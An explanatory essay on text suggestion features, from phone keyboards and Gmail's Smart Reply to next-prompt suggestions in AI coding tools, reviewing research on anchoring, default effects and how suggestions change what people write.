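# Text suggestion features and the user's own words: anchoring, autonomy and the data users leave behind

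## What are these features, and how do they decide what to propose?

A text suggestion feature is a part of an interface that proposes text the user could enter as their own. Phone keyboards offer the next word in a bar above the keys. Search engines list whole queries after the user types the first few letters (query autocompletion). Email programs and code editors show the rest of a sentence or line in grey at the cursor, and the user presses a key to accept this inline suggestion, or ghost text. In the newest kind, an AI assistant finishes its answer and then proposes replies the user could send.

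Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, suggests the user's next prompt. After a reply, a short grey message can appear in the empty input box, such as the next step of a multi-part request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Tab or the right arrow places the message in the box, Enter then sends it, and typing anything dismisses it. The model that runs the conversation also writes the suggestion, in a background request that costs little because it reuses the stored conversation. Claude Code often shows no suggestion, for example when the last response ended in an error or the user is in planning mode. If a user leaves many suggestions in a row unused, Claude Code shows them less often and displays a notice that using one will bring them back.

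Qwen Code, a similar tool from Alibaba, handles the Enter key differently. According to its documentation page, *Followup Suggestions*, Tab and the right arrow fill the box with the suggestion, but Enter accepts and submits it in one step, so an agent starts carrying out an instruction that was never in the box as a draft. Qwen Code's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status*, a developers' checklist, rates the key handling as fully aligned with Claude Code's, although Claude Code's documentation now describes two steps. Perhaps Claude Code once worked the same way. An experimental setting in Qwen Code, off by default, begins executing the suggested task before the user has submitted anything, so that the result is ready when the user accepts.

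The Qwen developers seem to have been unsure about the feature. According to their April 2026 release notes, they introduced it in one version of Qwen Code and turned it off by default in the next, to avoid interrupting users. The Qwen Code settings reference nevertheless lists it as on.

### From typing aids to next prompts

*RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (Higgs, McCallum and colleagues, 2021) traces predictive text from communication aids for novice and reluctant typists to a default feature of smartphones and popular email programs. Completion of search terms is about as old. *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2020) cites a 1986 study in which completion helped people find entries in a library information system more efficiently than a catalogue of short codes did.

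Suggestions became longer in email. Google engineers noticed that about a quarter of replies had 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks) or fewer, and built a system that offers three complete replies to an incoming message, which users can select with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, report that people were using it for 10% of all replies sent from phones in Google's Inbox app. Smart Compose, which continues the sentence a Gmail user is typing, followed in May 2018. Wu (2018) announced the design in *Smart Compose*, and *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) gives the technical account.

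Code editors now do more than finish the current line. Jiang, Li, Di and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group (2025) built Next Edit Suggestion, a tool in which one model predicts where in the file the programmer will make the next edit and a second model writes the change. Both use the history of earlier edits and need no typed instruction, and the first picks the right place 75.6% of the time. GitHub has trained a model for the same purpose in its Copilot assistant. Chatbots added ghost text for half-typed messages, and later next-prompt suggestions, which can appear before the user types anything.

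### The pipeline

Nearly all of these features gather context, produce candidate texts, rank them, decide whether to show anything, and then record what the user does. Smart Reply is old technology, but its designers documented every step, and most steps involve someone's decision about what people should be offered.

Smart Reply uses the incoming email as context, after removing greetings, sign-offs and quoted text and replacing names and numbers with placeholders. Smart Compose also uses the subject line and whatever the user has typed so far, and recomputes its suggestion at each keystroke. A next-prompt suggestion uses the conversation so far.

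To save computing, Smart Reply decides early whether to show suggestions. A small, fast neural network estimates the probability that the recipient will answer from a phone, using the words of the email and facts such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. The larger model runs only if the estimate passes a threshold, as it did for roughly 11% of messages.

That larger model scores replies. Given an original message *o*, it assigns a reply *r* of *m* words a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the message and on the words before it:

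P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | o, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

The system looks for the replies with the highest value, but only within a fixed list, because the most likely reply may be ungrammatical or too intimate (Kannan and colleagues give "your the best!" and "thanks hon!" as examples). To make the list, the engineers started from the few million most frequent anonymised sentences, grouped them by intent, and had human raters check the groups. A beam search builds replies word by word, keeps only the best few partial replies at each step, and discards any that cannot become a sentence on the list.

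The system also adjusts the model's ranking. It penalises replies that would fit almost any email, which removes a bare "Yes!" from the top ten, and it never shows two replies with the same intent. The model heavily favoured agreement, so if the top two replies include a clearly positive one and none of the top three is negative, a second search finds a refusal to put in third place. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The model's probabilities alone would have left out the refusal, which Kannan and colleagues included because they wanted to give users "a real choice". *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept this scheme. It applies a threshold, selects about 100 top-scoring candidates, then usually shows three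 varied ones.

Modern language models write suggestions freely instead of picking from a list, but designers still restrict them with filters. Qwen Code accepts only suggestions of 2 to 12 words, apart from commands and a few single words such as "commit". It rejects anything phrased in the assistant's voice and evaluative remarks such as "looks good" or "thanks". A user who would have typed "thanks" and stopped there sees either a suggestion for a further instruction or nothing. Higgs and colleagues show that a designer can skew suggestions by altering the input text, conditioning the model in training or processing its output. Their toy examples skew suggestions towards positive or negative sentiment.

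Inline features usually apply a confidence threshold as the last step before showing a suggestion. Meta (2021) reports that its feature for completing Facebook comments shows a suggestion beside the cursor only when the model calculates a strong confidence score. A high threshold gives fewer but better suggestions, and lowering it helps slow typists more but also distracts fast ones more.

The user can then accept the suggestion as it stands, accept and edit it, read it and type something else, or never look at it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Exposure means having seen a suggestion, whether or not the user accepted it, so it is at least as common as acceptance. It is harder to count because users may not read a suggestion that appears on the screen. In Smart Reply, users saw 78% of the distinct suggestions the system produced on a given day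 and used 31.9% of them.

The last step is logging, and Qwen Code records each suggestion as an event with ten fields. Some search engines learn from suggestions that nobody chose. Lehmann and Buschek cite work that adjusted later rankings using the position of unselected queries and the time users spent on them. A log normally cannot include the sentence the user would have written without the suggestion.

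### What the designers measure

Speed comes first, because a suggestion is useless once the user has typed the word. Wu put the limit for Smart Compose at about 100 milliseconds. One design, which processed the subject and the previous email in full, predicted well but was orders of magnitude too slow. The engineers accepted slightly worse predictions from a simpler model that averages the words in those fields, and they ran it on specialised chips. *Gmail Smart Compose* reports a delay under 60 milliseconds for 90% of requests.

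The usual public measure of benefit is saved typing, and by 2019 Smart Compose was saving users more than a billion characters a week. But fewer keystrokes do not guarantee faster writing. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2016 smartphone experiment by Quinn and Zhai in which attending to and using suggestions slowed people down on average.

Acceptance is the third measure. Smart Reply's 10% is the share of mobile replies written with the feature, not the share of displayed suggestions that people took. When the engineers switched off the diversity rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by a relative 7.5% or so, which gave them commercial as well as principled grounds for offering a refusal. They also concluded that showing suggestions slightly too often can be worthwhile, since an unused one is little trouble to the user. That is reasonable if the user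 loses only a glance, but it leaves out any effect that seeing suggestions has on people who decline them. GitHub has added another kind of target by training its edit suggestions against a large reasoning model's grades for correctness and readability.

None of these measures shows whether the accepted text is what the user would have written. *Chat-Ghosting* (Mishra, Mandal and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough comparison of methods for completing chatbot messages, illustrates this difficulty. It tested how different systems predict the rest of a message cut off at each character, using four collections of existing conversations, two between people and two between people and chatbots. One method looks up the most popular continuation in a trie, a tree that stores past messages letter by letter. Another, QueryBlazer, uses counts of short sequences of word fragments. The others are neural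 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

They simulated a user to calculate how much typing the suggestions save. For the message "who am I?" the simulated user types "w" and accepts "ho", types a space, rejects the suggestion "is", types "a" and accepts "m I?". The user types only three of the nine characters, a saving of two thirds.

On everyday English dialogue, the trie did best with messages that had occurred in its training data, where 49% of its suggestions matched the remaining text exactly. On new messages, none of its suggestions matched, and the best system, a small neural model called T5, reached 6%. QueryBlazer saved the most typing on new messages, 32%, with completions averaging only four characters. GPT-4, used without any training on such data, saved 12%. Long completions were much of the problem, since the simulated user rejects a completion for one wrong word at the end.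 Making T5 stop as soon as it became uncertain about the next token raised the typing it saved from 21% to 46%. All these models are far weaker than those in use in late 2026, so the percentages would surely be higher today.

The design of the test is less dated. The simulated user accepts a suggestion only if it matches the next characters of a message a real person had already written, so suggestions in this test can speed up the writing but never change the text. *Gmail Smart Compose* uses a comparable offline measure, exact match with what the writer went on to type. These tests compare suggestions with the person's own words, but nobody sees the suggestions. Live acceptance figures come from people who do see them, but there is no record of what those people would otherwise have written.

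### How much is left to the user

How much that gap matters depends on what the user has decided before the suggestion appears. The table orders the main kinds of feature by how much they propose beyond what the user has decided.

| Feature | What is there already | What an accepted suggestion settles |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | A sentence under way | One word |
| Phrase or sentence ending | The start of the sentence | The wording, and often the point |
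| Whole reply | Somebody else's message | The answer and its tone |
| Search query | A few letters | The question |
| Next prompt | The assistant's last response | What the user asks for next |

The order is rough. A searcher has typed something and a Smart Reply user has not, but the email being answered already narrows the possible replies, whereas a completed query can determine what the person is asking about. The length of a suggestion also changes what the user does. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), which presents an email tool that sits between sentence and whole-message suggestions, cites an earlier comparison by Fu and colleagues. In that comparison, people who were offered entire emails became editors and finished faster, while those who were offered sentences felt a stronger sense of agency and contributed more original content.

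A programmer who has just had a bug fixed might be about to ask why it happened when "Run the tests" appears in grey. If the programmer presses Enter, the question about the cause isn't asked, and the programmer may now think of testing as the obvious next step. The suggestion could have this effect even on someone who dismissed it, if the first wording acts as an anchor that pulls later judgement towards it, or if a ready-made message acts as a default. Whether or not the programmer's thinking changes, the conversation history loses information, because it shows a user who asked for tests and would look the same if the programmer had intended to ask for them all along. Anyone who later reads that history as evidence of what users want, or trains a model on it, can't tell from those three words which happened.

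## Why does a suggestion move someone who is free to ignore it?

The programmer can dismiss "Run the tests" by typing anything else, but the suggestion may still influence what they type. Two effects that psychologists have studied for decades might explain why. One is anchoring, in which a first value or wording pulls later judgements towards it, even when it carries no information. The other is the default effect, people's tendency to end up with whichever option applies if they do nothing. Text suggestions resemble both, but most are not strictly defaults, and nearly all anchoring research used numbers.

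### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65, although the number had no bearing on the question. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

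Tversky and Kahneman thought people adjust their answer away from the starting value and stop too soon. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from there. Both groups stopped far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

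Later researchers turned this idea of insufficient adjustment into a loop. A person checks whether the starting value is plausible, moves it if it isn't, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Many values usually seem plausible, so someone who comes down from 65 stops near the top of that range and someone who comes up from 10 stops near the bottom. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the loop as an equation. If every step has the same size and takes the same time, then after time *t*

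adjustment(t) = ⌊t / pause⌋ × strength

Here ⌊t / pause⌋ is the number of steps completed so far and *strength* is the size of each step. The adjustment stops growing after the person's last step. People in a hurry should therefore end up closer to the anchor.

Four preregistered studies with 898 participants did not support this. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was half or double the true length, with a hint about whether the true length was higher or lower. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high figures than after low ones, but a two-minute time limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. The test was not ideal, since people with the limit reported feeling no more hurried than the others. Most of them answered only about half of the 30 questions, in about half the time.

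The other main explanation is selective accessibility, which Strack and Mussweiler set out in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). On this account, the anchor brings matching thoughts to mind, and the person then bases the answer on them. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) gives the example of someone who compares New York's summer temperature with a high figure, remembers heatwaves, and still has them in mind when estimating the temperature.

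If so, an anchor should have no effect when it brings to mind only what the person would have thought of anyway. Bahník and Strack asked people for New York's average summer temperature. Those who had first compared the summer average with 102 °F answered 85.5 °F, against 82.2 °F for those given no anchor. Those who had compared the *annual* average with 102 °F answered 82.4 °F, about the same as with no anchor. Presumably the question about the whole year made them think of ordinary summer days, which they would have needed to think of anyway to answer.

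That result is elegant, but other findings count against the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of selective accessibility in five experiments and found none, and Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified. Anchoring is therefore well established, but its two best-known explanations are both in doubt.

*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), better known as the Many Labs project, repeated thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The four anchoring questions each showed a significant effect in every sample. Their effect sizes ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

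Instead of a wheel, Many Labs used statements about the quantity being estimated. Some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The first group's average estimate was about 2,850 miles, and the second group's was about 3,990. Both statements are true, and a person who doesn't know the distance has some reason to take either as a clue. The huge effects in Many Labs are therefore not evidence that people follow worthless numbers to the same extent.

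*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reports similar results. Across 2,601 effect sizes, the average difference between answers given after high and low anchors is 0.825 on a scale close to Cohen's *d*. The effect stays large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. But it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, when the anchor measures a different kind of thing from the answer, or when people have an incentive to be accurate. So Tversky and Kahneman's famous experiment may be an unusually strong case of a kind of anchoring that is normally weaker.

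Numbers that merely happen to be in view do not seem to anchor people's judgments. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce an effect of this kind. One found a *d* of 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original study. The other found strong anchoring with the standard method but none from incidental numbers, and its conclusion was that people have to think explicitly about an anchor for it to work. A grey suggestion should therefore not anchor users who don't read it, but it might anchor those who read and consider it.

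Someone in the middle of a sentence is busy, which may make them more susceptible to a suggestion, but the evidence on whether being busy strengthens anchoring is mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found stronger anchoring under cognitive load, when people had something else to keep in mind. A 2024 replication listed in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* found that load made no difference.

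### From numbers to words

A person can adjust a numerical estimate gradually from 65 down to 45, but there is no midpoint between "Run the tests" and "Why did that break?" Insufficient adjustment can therefore apply to wording only when a person accepts a suggestion and edits it. They might change one word of a sentence they would never have written and leave the rest. Selective accessibility applies more easily because it concerns which thoughts come to mind. A suggestion about tests would make the user think of tests, and what they type next would draw on that. This is close to what some researchers call reactive writing, in which people respond to proposed text instead of planning their own. However, selective accessibility is also the explanation that has done worst in replications.

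Direct evidence on verbal anchors is limited. Röseler and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Yik and others in which participants inferred the feelings of story characters, and the anchors were meanings instead of numbers. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure. This is a single result, and the study was not preregistered.

A simpler possibility is that people treat an anchor as information. Bahník and Strack describe this account but argue that it does not explain their own results. Someone asked whether New York is warmer or colder than −4 °F can infer that it is a cold place, because people normally ask questions for a reason. People can draw such inferences from words at least as well as from numbers.

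Many Labs included a similar test that used answer options in place of anchors. Participants reported how much television they watched a day on one of two scales. One scale ended at "more than two and a half hours", and the other began at that amount. People given the second scale were more likely to report watching over two and a half hours, apparently because they took the options as a guide to what is normal. The effect was moderate (*d* = 0.49). People could likewise take three proposed replies to an email, or a list of completed search queries, as a guide to what others write or what is polite. In another Many Labs experiment, photographs that happened to contain an American flag had no effect on people's political opinions.

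Anchoring is therefore most likely to carry over to text suggestions when the user reads the suggestion, finds it relevant and takes it as a hint. The numbers above don't show how large that effect is, and measuring it requires experiments with people writing text.

### Defaults

Organ donation is the standard example of a default. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some were told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and others were told that residents were donors unless they opted out. Both groups could change their status with a mouse click. A third group had to choose without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts that 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default.

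Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in countries where donors had to sign up, and between 86% and almost 100% in countries where people had to opt out. Part of that gap exists because an opt-out register counts everybody who has not objected, including people who have never thought about the question. Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that the default increased them from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many, including hospital infrastructure.

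In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the choice was yes or no, the default changed the share of people who took the option by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, and the default backfired in two.

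Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain the variation by three channels through which a default can work:

- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a sign of what whoever set it thinks they should do.
- **Endowment:** people feel that they already have the option, and they dislike giving things up.
- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.

Default effects were larger in studies whose design involved endorsement or endowment. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports no such pattern for ease and describes the support for its theory as partial. The result for ease is slightly surprising, since most people would think of that explanation first.

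### How large is the effect really?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 estimates of nudges' effects and got an average *d* of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several statistical models of how results go missing, and the estimate fell to 0.04. Szászi and colleagues used a single such model and got −0.01.

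Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge studies published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication.

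None of this settles how well defaults work. The nudge units mostly tested letters, emails and other messages, and hardly ever changed a default. Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults. The closest category is "structure", in which Mertens and colleagues group defaults with other changes to how options are arranged. The correction lowers the average for this category from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 if the analysis includes only the most precise estimate from each study. Both intervals start at zero and go above 0.4. In the first analysis, the data are about equally likely with and without an effect. In the second, they are roughly three times as likely with an effect as without one. For nudges that only provide information, the estimate is zero, with odds of more than ten to one against an effect in both analyses.

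Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on an assumption in both corrections that the true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centred on zero must contain about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that many failures went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did a little good, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Even in the corrected models, the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44.

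Those last two figures are less reassuring than they look, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average. They don't help a designer predict which half the next nudge will fall into. But the objection about variation is good, and Maier and colleagues themselves found signs of real differences between studies in almost every category.

For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own check for missing studies, which suggested that the true average effect was 0.80, higher than their estimate of 0.68. They advise caution about their checks, which can be unreliable when results vary this much. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. Some defaults seem to have large effects, but 0.68 is probably too high a forecast for a new one.

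### Is a text suggestion a default?

Ghost text combines a possible anchor with a low-effort option. The user reads some words and can accept them with one key press instead of typing a dozen or more. It usually isn't a default, because it disappears rather than taking effect if the user does nothing. A user who ignores "Run the tests" and types a question has not had to opt out of anything.

The three channels, endorsement, ease and endowment, apply unevenly to ghost text. Endorsement probably applies, since the suggestion comes from an assistant that has just done the work, and the user might expect it to be a good guide to what comes next. Ease works differently than it does with a default, where refusing takes effort. Refusing ghost text takes only the typing that the user would have done anyway, but accepting it saves that typing. Endowment hardly applies while the words are grey, because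 they are not yet the user's.

A prefilled field is different because pressing "Submit" sends the text already in it, and anyone who wants something else has to delete that text first. Data labellers who correct labels filled in by a machine are in this position, and so is anyone whose phone has autocorrect, which replaces a word as soon as they type a space.

The same suggestion can be an easy option in one program and a default in another. In Claude Code, the grey text is only an offer until the user presses Tab. It then becomes a default, because it is now a draft that will be sent as it stands unless the user changes it. In Qwen Code, pressing Enter without typing anything sends the suggestion. A user who presses no key still sends nothing, but people press Enter to send whatever they have, so the suggestion is a true default for anyone who presses it.

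The distinction matters because each case predicts something different.

| How the suggestion works | Whom it should affect | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | People who read it, even if they then write something else | Showing it only after they have decided what to write |
| Cheap option | People who accept it, especially slow typists and those who care little about the exact words | Making it harder to accept, or the typing easier |
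| True default | People who send without changing anything, whether or not they have read it | Requiring an active choice |

Attention has opposite effects in the first and last rows. If the research on incidental numbers is right, an anchor works only if someone reads it, whereas a default can work best on someone who is not paying attention. Suppose a program changes so that people send a suggested message by pressing Enter alone, instead of Tab and then Enter. If more people send the suggestion, the increase will include some who never considered it. But the change should make little difference to people who read the suggestion and type something else.

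An experiment could separate the effects of anchoring, ease and defaults by giving some people no suggestion, some a suggestion they can read but not accept, some ordinary ghost text, and some a prefilled box. The difference between the first two groups would measure anchoring in the broad sense, including any hint that people take from the suggestion. The difference between the second and third would measure the effect of making the suggestion easier to accept than to type, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure the effect of the default.

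How strongly people prefer one option should matter in all three cases. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that defaults influence organ donation so strongly because many people have no settled preference until somebody asks them. Writers surely have no settled preference about most phrases in a routine email, where "Sounds good" and "That works" are equally fine. A programmer with a definite question in mind is more likely to have one.

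In their online experiment, making donation the default barely changed the share who agreed to donate, 82% against 79% with no default, because most people were willing to donate anyway. A prefilled message that matches what most users want to say would likewise hardly change the overall mix of messages. The average could therefore look harmless, and any harm would fall on the few who wanted to say something else but pressed Enter.

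## Do suggestions change what people write and what they search for?

Researchers who test keyboards have usually asked people to copy sentences, because copying makes speed and errors easy to compare. But copying can't show whether suggestions change what people write, because the content is already fixed. Testing that requires experiments in which people compose their own text, and the best of these include some writing without suggestions. If suggestions only saved typing, texts written with and without them would look the same.

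### Reviews, captions and emails

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones, about places they had liked and places they had not. The keyboard suggested phrases as well as single words, and the researchers skewed the phrases towards positive sentiment for half of the reviews and negative sentiment for the other half. The system generated up to 400 candidate phrases at each point, then replaced the three most likely with more positive (or more negative) ones that were at least 36% as likely as the phrases they replaced. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as hints about what to write.

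Raters then scored how much positive content each sentence had, from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 when the suggested phrases were positive and 0.98 when they were negative. That gap is about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant. Negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how either set of reviews would compare with reviews written without them.

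Suggestions can lean positive even when nobody skews the system on purpose. The researchers also trained a system on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating and asked raters to compare its phrases with what reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, raters found the system's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear lean toward positive or negative.

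*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), by the same three researchers, adds the missing comparison with unaided writing. In the experiment, 109 people each wrote captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when the model was confident. The researchers counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the model's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter. This measure depends only on the text, so it works equally well for captions written without suggestions.

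| Suggestions shown | Predictable words | Other words | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |

With suggestions always on the screen, captions had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60) and were about three quarters of a word shorter than without them. Hiding suggestions below a confidence threshold did not restore the lost words. Captions were shortest in that condition, although the difference in length from always showing suggestions was small and uncertain.

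Arnold and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A writer who had "hitter" in mind might see "man" and use it instead. Or the writer might skip a word: someone about to type "green" in "on a green tennis court" sees "tennis", accepts it, and leaves out the colour. Of the captions people wrote without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where such a skip could have happened. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the data, so it is a conjecture. Colour words seemed to become rarer, but the model did not have access to the photographs and offered the same words for all of them. A current model would receive the photograph as input and might well suggest "red" for a red shirt.

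Participants named the always-on keyboard as the most helpful 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. They also left far fewer typos when they had suggestions. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did.

People can draw on more stock phrases when writing email. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four emails, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a job reference. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further on old business emails, offered zero, one, three or six phrases of up to four words. The emails were about 46 words long however many phrases the model offered.

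| Phrases offered | Acceptance rate per list | Words from suggestions | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 196 seconds |
| 1 | 10% | 15 | 188 seconds |
| 3 | 15% | 22 | 209 seconds |
| 6 | 19% | 20 | 247 seconds |

When people were shown more suggested phrases, they accepted more and edited less of what they accepted, but they didn't write faster. Emails took significantly longer to write with six suggestions than with one or none. Non-native speakers of English accepted more suggestions than native speakers (17% against 12%), and their acceptance rose more steeply with the number of suggestions shown.

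Buschek and colleagues compared four-word sequences in emails written with and without suggestions to see whether the wording had changed. "Please let me know" was 10 to 20 times as common with suggestions in two of the tasks. In the birthday emails, sequences with "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without suggestions. These ratios are the most extreme from a long list, and only about 39 emails per task were written without suggestions, so a few people who like the word "lovely" could produce a ratio of 14. Suggestions plausibly led people to swap one stock phrase for another, but the size of the effect is unknown.

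### Replies in conversation

Someone who taps a smart reply lets the system choose all of its wording. In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app the researchers had built. Each person was randomly assigned to have Google's smart replies available or not. Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent, and people who had them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

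People with smart replies also wrote in a slightly more positive tone. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at what people had typed themselves.

The second experiment tested tone directly by giving 291 pairs either Google's smart replies, replies chosen for being positive, replies chosen for being negative, or none. Conversations with the negative replies were more negative than those with the positive ones (*d* = 0.35) or with Google's (*d* = 0.32). Again, the conditions hardly differed once the researchers removed the smart replies. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, in which smart replies were more positive than people's own messages but did not make the messages that users composed more positive.

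Here, the suggestions gave people an easy option but had little effect on those who saw them and typed something else. They did change the conversations, because replies were offered at random and people offered negative ones sent more negative messages. The evidence is weaker for the real product, since conversations with Google's suggested replies were not significantly more positive than conversations with no suggestions.

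Suggestions may also influence people who never saw them. In the first experiment, people whose partner used more smart replies wrote more positive messages, not counting any smart replies they sent themselves. To estimate this effect, Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment of smart replies to the partner as an "instrument", a source of variation that could affect the other person only through the partner's messages. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.031), but it is plausible, since people who get a friendly message tend to answer in kind.

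### Do writers become more alike?

If a system offers everyone its most likely words, the people who accept them should sound more alike, and more like the people who wrote its training data. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, with at least 50 words on each, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The study randomly gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. The others wrote without help.

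Participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%. They dismissed more than two thirds of the rest within half a second, probably without reading them. Acceptance rose from 9% in the first third of a task to 16% in the last. The average acceptance rate per essay was 25% for Indians and 19% for Americans. These averages are higher than 12.3% presumably because people who accept a lot finish sooner and see fewer suggestions. The share of the finished text that came from the model matters more, and even with these low acceptance rates it was 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans.

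Suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds in India (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds in the United States (about 30%). The difference between the two savings was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that Americans benefited more. They cite Americans' higher writing speed *per accepted suggestion*, which divides a person's whole writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions they accepted. People who accept more suggestions will therefore tend to score lower, even if the suggestions suit them equally well. They also report that Indians more often edited what they had accepted (in 63.5% of tasks against 59.4%), but the gap is smaller than the sampling error in either figure.

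The evidence on style is better. To measure it, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of essays on the same topic:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). Essays from the same country were also more alike with suggestions, by *d* = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States.

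A similarity score between two groups' essays can't show which group moved towards the other. To find out, the researchers compared essays by Indians who had suggestions with essays by Americans who had none, and essays by Americans who had suggestions with essays by Indians who had none. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of unaided Americans (*d* = 0.22) than they brought Americans' writing to that of unaided Indians (*d* = 0.12). The direction is plausible, but both effects are small, and the tiny *p*-values mean little because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent.

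A second method measured how accurately a simple statistical classifier could identify which country an essay came from using its embedding. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for essays written with them. For the leave-request emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, close to the roughly 55% that always guessing the larger group would have scored. The emails matter most here because they contain no favourite foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, so the classifier had been relying on how people asked for leave. However, only 65 of these emails were written with suggestions.

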